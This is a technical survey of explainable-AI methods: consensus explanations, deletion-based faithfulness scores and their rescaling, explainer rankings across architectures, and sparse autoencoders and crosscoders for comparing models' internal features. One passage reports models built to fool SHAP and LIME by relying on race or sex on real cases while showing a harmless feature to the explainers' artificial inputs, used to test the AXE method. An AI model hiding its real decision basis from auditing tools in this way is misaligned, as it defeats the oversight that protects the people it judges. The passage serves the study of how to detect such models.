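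In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) explained how more than 80 networks classified each image, put the explanations on a common scale and averaged them. They then gave each network a consensus score for how similar its explanations were to the average. On photographs of birds, the average matched the bird's outline better than any single network's explanations did. Networks with higher consensus scores were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.81 on a large general collection of photographs when the explainer was LIME.

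The consensus score doesn't measure whether an explanation is faithful. It can be low because the explainer failed or because the network works in an unusual way. A shortcut that most of the networks share would become part of the consensus. The outlines show where the birds are in the photographs, but not what any particular network used.

### Should explanations show how models differ?

A bank choosing between good models may want to know how they differ. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should reveal these differences, a principle they call model relativism. This principle is a reason not to judge every model's explanation against a single ideal answer, because an explainer could then score well by hiding how a model differs from the others.

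The Fisher vector classifier that recognized horses from a copyright tag shows how consensus can conflict with faithfulness. In a large committee of classifiers, the consensus explanation would probably highlight the horse, which would show a researcher what part of the image most models rely on. But an engineer deciding whether to use this classifier needs to know about the tag. A faithful heatmap of the tag would get a low consensus score, while a misleading one of the horse would get a high score.

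Rawal and colleagues use a method called AXE to evaluate explanations without an ideal answer to compare them with. For each person in a dataset, AXE takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks as most important and finds the $k$ people most similar on those features. It then predicts the model's label for the original person from the model's labels for those $k$ people. The score is the share of people for whom this prediction is correct. AXE uses the model's labels instead of the true outcomes because the aim is to find out what the model depends on. It also uses only real cases, so the model's behavior on impossible combinations of features can't affect the score.

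The researchers tested AXE on models built to deceive SHAP or LIME. These models based their decisions on race or sex in real cases, but on a harmless feature when given the artificial inputs that the explainers create. In all ten tests, AXE scored an explanation naming the protected feature higher than one naming a harmless decoy. For one credit model, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. Two measures based on altering the inputs failed in three and seven of the tests, respectively.

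These were favorable conditions for AXE, because each model's decisions depended on a single feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations themselves. The method also only partly satisfies the principle behind it. Its score depends on the data, the explanation and the model's labels, but on nothing else about the model, so any explanation gets the same score for two models that label everyone in the dataset the same way. AXE therefore can't distinguish the tree model from the linear model in the loan example, or identify which of two identical columns a model uses.

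The two sides of this dispute are mostly answering different questions. Model class reliance, partial orders and consensus describe what good models can or must do, given the data. A scientist looking for risk factors for a disease should care about this, because a feature that matters in only one of many good models is weak evidence about the disease. But an explanation of a particular model has to include any behavior that other models don't share, and an engineer working on that model may need to see exactly those differences.

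### What should a rejected applicant be told?

A person who asks why a bank rejected them is asking about the model that made the decision. The reason may still depend heavily on the bank's choice of model. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often the reasons would change for 1,000 people in each of two credit datasets and one insurance dataset. They compared 100 networks that differed only in their seed. They also trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and compared the 36 best. All the models used the same version of SHAP with the same samples:

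| Dataset | Top three reasons differ: new seed | Top three reasons differ: another of the best models | A top-five reason changes sign: new seed | A top-five reason changes sign: another of the best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Serious late payments | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 1% | 24% |

The top three reasons count as different if the features or their signs differ, regardless of order. In the credit card data, two of the best models, chosen at random, were more likely than not to disagree about whether one of the main reasons helped or hurt the applicant. The 36 models differed in hyperparameters and training data, and possibly in kind, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of model. In some cases, models that gave different reasons also made different decisions. But agreement on the prediction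 didn't help much to identify people with stable explanations. In two of the datasets, it was almost unrelated to agreement on the reasons.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for each case, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that predict the same label. When the score from four models was above 0.7, their explanations agreed with a fifth model's 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests sending low-scoring cases to a human reviewer instead of giving the person any one model's explanation.

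A low score is a good reason for a review, because the stated reason depends on a choice the applicant had no part in. But the explanation can still be right about the model that rejected them, and replacing it with a consensus explanation could be worse. For the applicant with only a steady income, averaging the two models' SHAP values gives +1.25 for income and −1.25 for the address, which is wrong for both models.

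The bank can truthfully tell this applicant, "Our current model lowered your score because your address isn't verified." It would need other evidence to say that people without a verified address are less likely to repay.

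## Can scores of explanation quality be compared between models?

Suppose the bank wants to know whether explanations of its new model are more faithful than those of the old one. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by deleting an input's features in the order of importance that the explanation gives. If the explanation has found the features that matter, the model's output should fall quickly. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall over all the steps:

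$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-r_{1:i}})\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of features, $r$ is the order of removal, and $x_{-r_{1:i}}$ is the input without the first $i$ features in that order. The two most common scores apply this formula to opposite orders:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r_{\text{most important first}})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r_{\text{least important first}})$$

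High comprehensiveness is good. So is low sufficiency, because removing unimportant features should leave the output about the same. Some researchers average over only a few steps. For short texts, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five tokens, masking them for comprehensiveness and keeping only them for sufficiency.

### Correct explanations with different scores

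Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show with small examples that these scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. Two of their models are linear:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

At the input $(1,1,1,1)$, both output 1, and each feature's correct attribution is simply its weight. Removing a feature sets it to 0. With these correct attributions, the output falls as follows:

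| Features removed | $f_1$, most important first | $f_1$, least important first | $f_2$, most important first | $f_2$, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The explanation of $f_2$ scores better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although both explanations are perfect. The output of $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature, so it falls faster. Relying on few features may be a good property in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately.

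Interactions also affect the scores. Two further models combine the features in pairs:

$$f_{\text{OR}} = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

The OR model needs only one feature from each pair, while the AND model needs both. For the OR model, the order with the highest AOPC removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. The output falls by 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, which averages 0.6. For the AND model, removing $x_1$ and then $x_3$ brings the output to 0, so the falls are 0.7, 1, 1 and 1, which averages 0.925. The lowest possible averages are 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model. The worst ordering for the AND model therefore has higher comprehensiveness than the best ordering for the OR model.

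### Rescaling the scores

Edin and colleagues propose finding the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering could reach for a given model and input, then rescaling the score to that range:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The paper's equation instead subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which is probably a mistake because it would put every score between −1 and 0. After rescaling, the correct explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. A raw comprehensiveness of 0.7 becomes 0.8 for $f_1$ and 0.64 for $f_2$.

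Subtracting one raw score from the other doesn't solve the problem. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, reports the area between the curves for the two deletion orders, which amounts to comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. For the correct explanations, this difference is 0.25 for $f_1$ and 0.55 for $f_2$.

The exact version of the method tries all $N!$ orderings, or 479 million for a text of 12 words. The output depends only on which words remain, so storing the results would reduce this to 4,096 runs of the model. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search. To find the highest value, the search first removes each feature on its own and keeps the $B$ removals that lower the output most. It then extends each of these by every remaining feature, keeps the $B$ sequences with the largest total fall so far, and repeats this until no features remain. A second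 search keeps the smallest totals to find the lowest value.

A narrow beam can miss the best ordering when features matter only in combination. In the OR model, removing any single feature leaves the output unchanged, so a beam of 1 might start with $x_3$. It would then remove $x_4$ and find a highest value of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the beam size $B$ until the results stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but one needed 1,000, and they suspect that interactions of this kind were the reason.

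Beam search takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for an ordinary AOPC score. With a beam of 5, a 100-token text took about a minute on a powerful GPU, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The limits don't depend on the explainer, so one search per model and input is enough to rescale any number of explainers' scores.

### Does rescaling change the results?

To find out, Edin and colleagues used twelve language models based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Each had been fine-tuned on one of five datasets. Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 contain positive and negative reviews, AG-News news articles on different topics, and SNLI pairs of sentences that may imply or contradict each other. They tested eight explainers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and DecompX, a method designed for transformers.

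On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

The researchers then ranked the models by faithfulness for each explainer, and the explainers for each model. The table shows how similar the rankings were before and after rescaling, using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders:

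| Dataset | Models, by comprehensiveness | Explainers, by comprehensiveness | Models, by sufficiency | Explainers, by sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Rescaling usually changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explainers, except for sufficiency on SNLI. On the three review datasets, though, it barely changed the models' comprehensiveness rankings, while it changed their sufficiency rankings considerably. The AG-News and SNLI results are less certain because only three models were trained on each, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.33.

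The explainers' stable rankings are unsurprising. For one model and one input, every explainer's score is rescaled in the same way, so their order can't change. The order can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because rescaling gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of possible scores.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare raw AOPC scores between models. Some propose ways to train models to be easier to explain, for example by making them robust to misleading inputs. If such training makes a model rely on fewer words, its scores can improve even when its explanations are no more faithful. Edin and colleagues didn't recalculate the studies' results, so the conclusions may still be right, but the raw scores aren't enough to establish them.

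The practice continues in newer work. Spieker and colleagues report AOPC scores for SHAP between 0.73 and 0.88 for the near-best models of California house prices, and take them as confirmation that the explanations are faithful to each model. That gap of 0.15 is as large as the gap between the scores of $f_1$ and $f_2$, whose explanations are both perfect.

### Equal ranges, unequal tests

Some differences between models remain after rescaling. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. All the other explainers also did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the explainers' assumptions, such as that features act independently, may fit the RoBERTa model's internal workings less well, but they haven't tested this.

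The OR and AND models show another possible reason. Their exact Shapley values, measured against an input of all zeros, are the same: 0.35 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 0.15 for $x_3$ and $x_4$. Removing the features in this order gives a rescaled comprehensiveness of 1 for the OR model but only 0.73 for the AND model. For sufficiency, the AND model scores 0, the best possible, and the OR model scores 0.27. Rescaling gives both models the same range, but exact Shapley explanations can still score differently within it. This is because a deletion score is best for the ordering that lowers the output fastest, and Shapley values don't measure that.

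Other scores have their own difficulties with interactions. Infidelity, one of the tests that Shanklin and colleagues compare, checks how well the attributions predict changes in the output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the input. The correct explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ both get a perfect score of 0 without any rescaling. But no list of attributions can get a perfect score for the OR model, because the attributions would have to meet conflicting requirements. Removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone changes nothing, so each should have an attribution of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 0.7, so their attributions should add up to 0.7. Edin and colleagues expect similar problems with several other scores that compare attributions with changes in the output.

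### What should replace a missing feature?

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any the model has seen, such as a review with half its words masked. The output may fall because the input is strange rather than because the missing words were important. Rescaling can't separate these effects, since the highest and lowest scores come from equally strange inputs. AXE avoids this problem by using only real cases.

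GPT-2 may be an example. It has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced the missing words with the token that marks the end of a text. On SNLI, its comprehensiveness and sufficiency were then similar, as if the order in which words were replaced made little difference. The researchers suspect that end-of-text tokens in the middle of a sentence disrupted the model even when the replaced words were unimportant. If so, a comparison of scores between GPT-2 and BERT would partly reflect their different replacement tokens.

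The choice of replacement can also determine which explainer scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 explainers on the image network ResNet-50, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels in eleven ways, including with zeros, average colors, noise and shuffled pixels, and the ranking of explainers by deletion score changed greatly depending on the replacement.

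They also prove that this happens with linear models. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$. Replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers the output by 4 and replacing $x_1$ lowers it by 3, so an explainer that multiplies slopes by inputs ranks the features in the best order. But if the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, the output changes three times as much for $x_1$ as for $x_2$, so the features should be ranked by slope alone. The test then mostly measures whether the explainer and the evaluator treat a missing feature the same way.

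A good replacement would remove the information without making the image strange. Picard and colleagues found that the replacements that removed more information also moved the images further from anything in the training data. They also found that insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first, ranked the explainers more consistently. But about 80% of its score came from images unlike the training data, so the consistency isn't very reassuring.

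Filling the gap with realistic content doesn't always help either. Suppose a network recognizes a husky by the snow behind it. A program that replaces the snow with a plausible background may well paint more snow. The prediction would then stay the same, and an explanation that correctly identified the snow would fail the test.

Picard and colleagues instead generate a replacement image for each network that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This gave a better trade-off for the networks they tested. However, the images differed widely between networks, and they conclude that no single image is empty for every model. This complicates comparisons between models. The same gray square may remove more information for one model than for another, but if each model has its own replacement image, the models are no longer tested under the same conditions.

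### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", handles strange inputs by training a new model on similar ones. As Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, it removes the features that an explainer ranks highest from both the training and the test images, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures how far accuracy falls on the altered test images. A larger fall gives the explainer a better score.

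The new model was trained on data with gaps, but the explanation describes the original model. Suppose the data contains two identical columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the bank's model uses only $x_1$. A faithful explanation gives $x_1$ all the credit. If ROAR removes $x_1$ from the data, the retrained model can use $x_2$ and be just as accurate, so the faithful explanation gets the worst possible result. ROAR is better suited to finding which information a task requires than to testing an explanation of a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues exclude it from their framework for faithfulness tests because it changes the model.

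ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training new models for every explainer. Removing pixels can leak information too, since the shape of the removed area may reveal what was in the picture. A later method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), addresses the leak by filling in missing pixels with noisy estimates. Its designers found that, with ROAD, rankings depended less on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. When Duan and colleagues tried it on two networks trained on different datasets, none of the rankings correlated strongly.

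### Do rankings of explainers carry over to other models?

Benchmarks are meant to make such tests easier to repeat. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) provides six explainers, eight datasets and 16 trained models, all neural networks or logistic regressions. Because everyone can use the same models, differences between explainers don't come from differences in training. Quantus, another widely used tool, is a library of quality measures that researchers can apply to their own models. It has no public leaderboard.

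OpenXAI also includes artificial data for which the important features are known. As in the simulations by Cickovic and Serafino, a faithful explanation could look wrong if the model used features merely correlated with the important ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore generate independent features in well-separated groups, so that any accurate model must use the intended ones.

A leaderboard of explainers is most useful if its winner also does well on models it doesn't include, and the evidence for this is mixed. The most favorable evidence comes from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), which tested 17 explainers with 20 quality measures on photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes. The study compared ranks because the raw scores have no meaning of their own. The rankings usually carried over well between model architectures, except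 for LRP and the Grad-CAM family, which both depend on a network's internal structure.

The choice of measure mattered more in some cases. For images, one attention-based explainer ranked first on three faithfulness tests and last on another.

Duan and colleagues found less agreement between models. They ranked eight explainers by deletion scores for convolutional networks trained on several image collections. The rankings correlated strongly (above 0.8) in only two of 18 comparisons between two networks on the same data. Part of the disagreement with Klein and colleagues may come from the choice of explainers. Klein and colleagues included LIME and KernelSHAP, which did badly on most of the faithfulness tests for images, and explainers that consistently rank low make rankings look stable. Duan and colleagues left both out, and explainers with similar scores can easily swap places.

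Rankings of explainers also agree only weakly across newer architectures. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) used Quantus to test 13 explainers on one convolutional network and seven kinds of transformer or hybrid. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.35, and only 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the transformers. The rankings are based on whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. This doesn't test faithfulness, because a faithful heatmap would fail if the classifier relied on a copyright tag outside the box.

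Their two measures of faithfulness were even less helpful. One tests whether removing random sets of pixels changes the output more when those pixels have higher attributions. Its averages were all between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish the explainers. The measure removed only 224 of an image's 50,176 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, so it may have been too weak to detect real differences. On the other measure, Grad-CAM scored 0.23 for the convolutional network and −0.09 for a transformer. We can't tell how much of that difference is due to Grad-CAM without knowing what scores were possible for each model.

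The reverse problem occurs when researchers use one explainer to rank models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, fine-tuned three networks to recognize lung diseases in X-rays and measured how much their heatmaps overlapped before and after. They used only images that all three networks classified correctly both times:

| Explainer | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
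|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The top two networks swap places when the explainer changes, but ResNet50V2 is last both times. Elangovan and Ting argue that researchers should test several explainers before calling a model's explanations stable, or limit the claim to the explainer they used. Stability also differs from faithfulness, since fine-tuning may have changed what a network relies on.

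Rankings of explainers seem most reliable within a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved one network at several points during training and found that the ranking changed little after the halfway point. If the bank briefly continues training the same network, it can probably keep the explainer that worked best, but it should run the comparison again if it switches to another architecture.

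## Can the internal features of different neural networks be compared?

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that attributions show where a model found its evidence, but not what the model has learned. Suppose two language models read a loan applicant's letter, and perfectly faithful attributions give the word "late" the highest relevance in both. The two heatmaps would look the same even if the word activated a representation of late payments in one model and a representation of a death in the family ("my late father") in the other.

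To see this difference, researchers study a network's activity, the numbers each layer calculates from an input. They do this most often with language models, where much of what affects the output isn't a word in the text. For example, a model may refuse a request because its activity represents the request as harmful, even if no single word in the request is harmful.

Neuron activity is hard to compare across networks. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 12 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 12 in another. Swapping neurons 12 and 40 along with all their connections leaves every output unchanged. Networks also differ in how many neurons they have, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation for this is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and that each concept is a direction, or pattern of activity,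 across many neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find such directions. They run the original network on a large amount of text and record the activity $x$ at one layer for each token. An encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$, which is usually much longer, and a decoder uses $f$ to rebuild $x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

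ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the value of one internal feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Together, the directions form the dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, so that a token activates perhaps 40 out of thousands. The directions have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. A newer version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values.

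The features have no names at first, so researchers or a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a description, such as "adverbs of frequency". They can check the description by testing how well it predicts which other texts activate the feature.

As with the encoding of input features, the choice of dictionary size, sparsity ($\lambda$ or $k$) and random seed affects the result.

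### How many features reappear with a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features and received the same texts in the same order, so only the random seed differed. An algorithm paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

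The two runs shared only 42% of their features. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the overlap was 30%. Both runs used the same language model, so this variation does not come from retraining it. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in no other run. The overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and more active features per token, and higher after longer training. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty shared more features across runs than TopK autoencoders did.

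Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a higher figure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Their dictionaries were half as large as those for Pythia, and they compared only the decoder directions, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Removing the stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

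The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activity in every run. The coordinate pairs $x_1, x_2$ and $u, v$ are a simple example, since each pair can express everything the other can, though they share no coordinate. For unstable features, it makes more sense to compare the parts of the space they cover together than to look for individual matches.

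### What happens when the dictionary grows?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features each. The second-smallest had 1,536 features, and 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smallest autoencoder tended to lower its reconstruction error, which means they carried information it had been missing.

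Many other features in the larger dictionaries were variations on those in the smaller ones. Some came from one feature splitting into several. Earlier research had found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Others were combinations of features, which the sparsity penalty encourages.

Suppose a network represents late payments along the direction $(1, 0)$ and mortgages along $(0, 1)$, and a letter about a late mortgage payment produces the activity $(2, 2)$. A dictionary with only these two directions needs the values 2 and 2 to reconstruct this activity, which incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$. A larger dictionary can add a third direction, $(0.71, 0.71)$, and reconstruct the same activity with a single value of 2.83, which reduces the penalty to $2.83\lambda$. Training therefore favors the combined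 feature, even though it adds no information.

Leask and colleagues looked for real combinations by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people and Germany, among others. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

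If two autoencoders trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between two models is no evidence that the models differ. Before comparing models, the bank should train several autoencoders on each one to see how much their features vary.

### Building a common feature space

Researchers have proposed several ways to describe different networks in the same internal features. Each makes some things the same by construction and leaves others to be discovered:

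| Proposal | Same by construction | Discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Match separately trained features by their activity | The inputs | Which features are active on the same inputs |
| Train one dictionary on several models | The inputs and the numbering of the features | Whether each model, on its own, activates a feature on the same inputs |
| Test concepts that people define | The concepts and the examples of them | Whether each model represents a concept and how it affects the output |

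The first approach is to run both networks on the same texts and pair features whose values rise and fall together. Models can divide the same text into different tokens, so a program first has to join neighboring tokens until the pieces from both models cover the same text. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that this kind of matching pairs only a minority of features.

Recent results on how closely Mamba's features correspond to those of transformers differ widely. Mamba is a kind of language model that carries forward a running summary of the text, whereas transformers use attention. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) found that 99.98% of a Mamba model's features had a match in Pythia, a transformer. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features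 are transferable between Mamba and transformers.

The first figure comes from a lenient test, which required a Jaccard score (the number of items two sets share, divided by the number in at least one of them) above 0.35. Two sets of 100 items pass if they have 52 in common. The test also takes each feature's best match from thousands of candidates, which makes a passing score more likely by chance. The second paper found that the two architectures had similar activity (0.78) but low functional similarity (0.23), and concludes that features that look alike often encode different information. Two features can be active on the same letters even if one raises the credit score and the other lowers it.

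### One dictionary for several models

A universal sparse autoencoder gives each network its own encoder and decoder but uses one numbered list of features. At each training step, Thasarathan and colleagues choose a network $i$ at random, encode its activity as $f^{(i)}$ and use this to rebuild the activity of all $M$ networks:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \bigl\|x^{(j)} - D^{(j)} f^{(i)}\bigr\|$$

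Here $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder of network $j$. Training favors solutions in which feature 500 carries the same information in every network, but the feature may still be active on different inputs in different networks.

The researchers trained 6,144 features on three vision models. More than 1,000 were active about equally often in all three. However, only 27% to 34% of the activations in any one model occurred on the same part of the same image in the other two. Activations coincided more often for the features that contributed most to the reconstructions. A few features belonged almost entirely to one model, DINOv2, including features for lines that converge toward a vanishing point.

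Between 23% and 38% of the universal features had a match in an autoencoder trained on a single network. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Some of the mismatch could also come from the random seed, since even two autoencoders trained on the same network share only some of their features.

Ognev and colleagues show how easily a shared dictionary can exaggerate agreement between models. They trained one dictionary on four language models with about a billion parameters each. In one mode, the models vote on which features are active for a piece of text, and all of them use the same selection. In the other, each model selects its own features. When the models voted, an earlier method, SPARC, had a higher correlation between the models' feature values than their method, SharedSAE. When each model selected alone, SharedSAE had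 the higher correlation. The second comparison is more informative because voting builds some of the agreement into the measurement.

SharedSAE prepares for this during training by having one randomly chosen model make the selection half the time. Its features explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activity as separate autoencoders did. They also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as features that were trained separately and matched afterward. Among features with clear descriptions, a single shared description worked about as well as separate descriptions of the separate autoencoders' features. This is encouraging because training didn't directly reward shared meanings, although it did reward features that could rebuild one model's activity from another's.

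*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead translates each model's activity into a common space and trains one autoencoder there. For 590 candidate features, the sets of inputs that most activated the same feature in two models overlapped with a median Jaccard score of 0.57. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that methods such as universal autoencoders and SPARC align only the feature numbers, because each model keeps its own version of every concept.

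### Features that only seemed unique

Researchers use another kind of shared dictionary, the crosscoder, mainly to find differences between models. It calculates one set of feature values from both models' activity, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of the language model Gemma 2 2B with a version trained for chat. A feature whose direction has zero length in the base model contributes nothing to rebuilding that model's activity. Earlier researchers had suggested that such "chat-only" features were concepts introduced by the chat training.

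Minder and colleagues found that many of them came from the crosscoder's own training objective, which penalizes each feature $j$ by

$$f_j\bigl(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\bigr)$$

where $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ are its two directions. This can erase a weak contribution. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activity and 0.3 to the base model's, and the penalty has a weight of 0.6. The crosscoder then chooses each contribution $c$ to minimize

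$$(1-c)^2 + 0.6c \quad \text{(chat)}, \qquad (0.3-c)^2 + 0.6c \quad \text{(base)}$$

with $c$ at least 0. The solutions are 0.7 and 0, so the concept looks unique to the chat model although both models have it.

The penalty also does not favor one shared feature over two exclusive ones. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature with value $f$ adds $f(1+1) = 2f$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept, each with value $f$, also add $f + f = 2f$.

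To detect these errors, the researchers find the multiplier that makes a chat-only feature best explain the base model's activity, then divide it by the corresponding multiplier for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The ratio is 0.3 in the example of the erased contribution. Under a more detailed version of this test, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features weren't really specific to the chat model.

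The researchers recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values in each batch of texts, so splitting a shared concept into two features uses two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the test. To see whether these features mattered, they added features to the base model's activity and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the top features ranked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, while adding the other half closed 6%.

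*ChronoLens*, a 2026 study of language change, uses another safeguard against features that look specific to one condition even when there is no systematic difference. It trains a "null" crosscoder for comparison and uses the real crosscoder's results only if it finds at least twice as many condition-specific features as the null one. Researchers comparing models could use a similar control.

### Models with different architectures

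Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favor shared features, so Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model. Some features are therefore exclusive by construction, whether or not the models differ. On artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, but usually also produced more false positives. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) found no significant difference between the two designs in a test on tool use.

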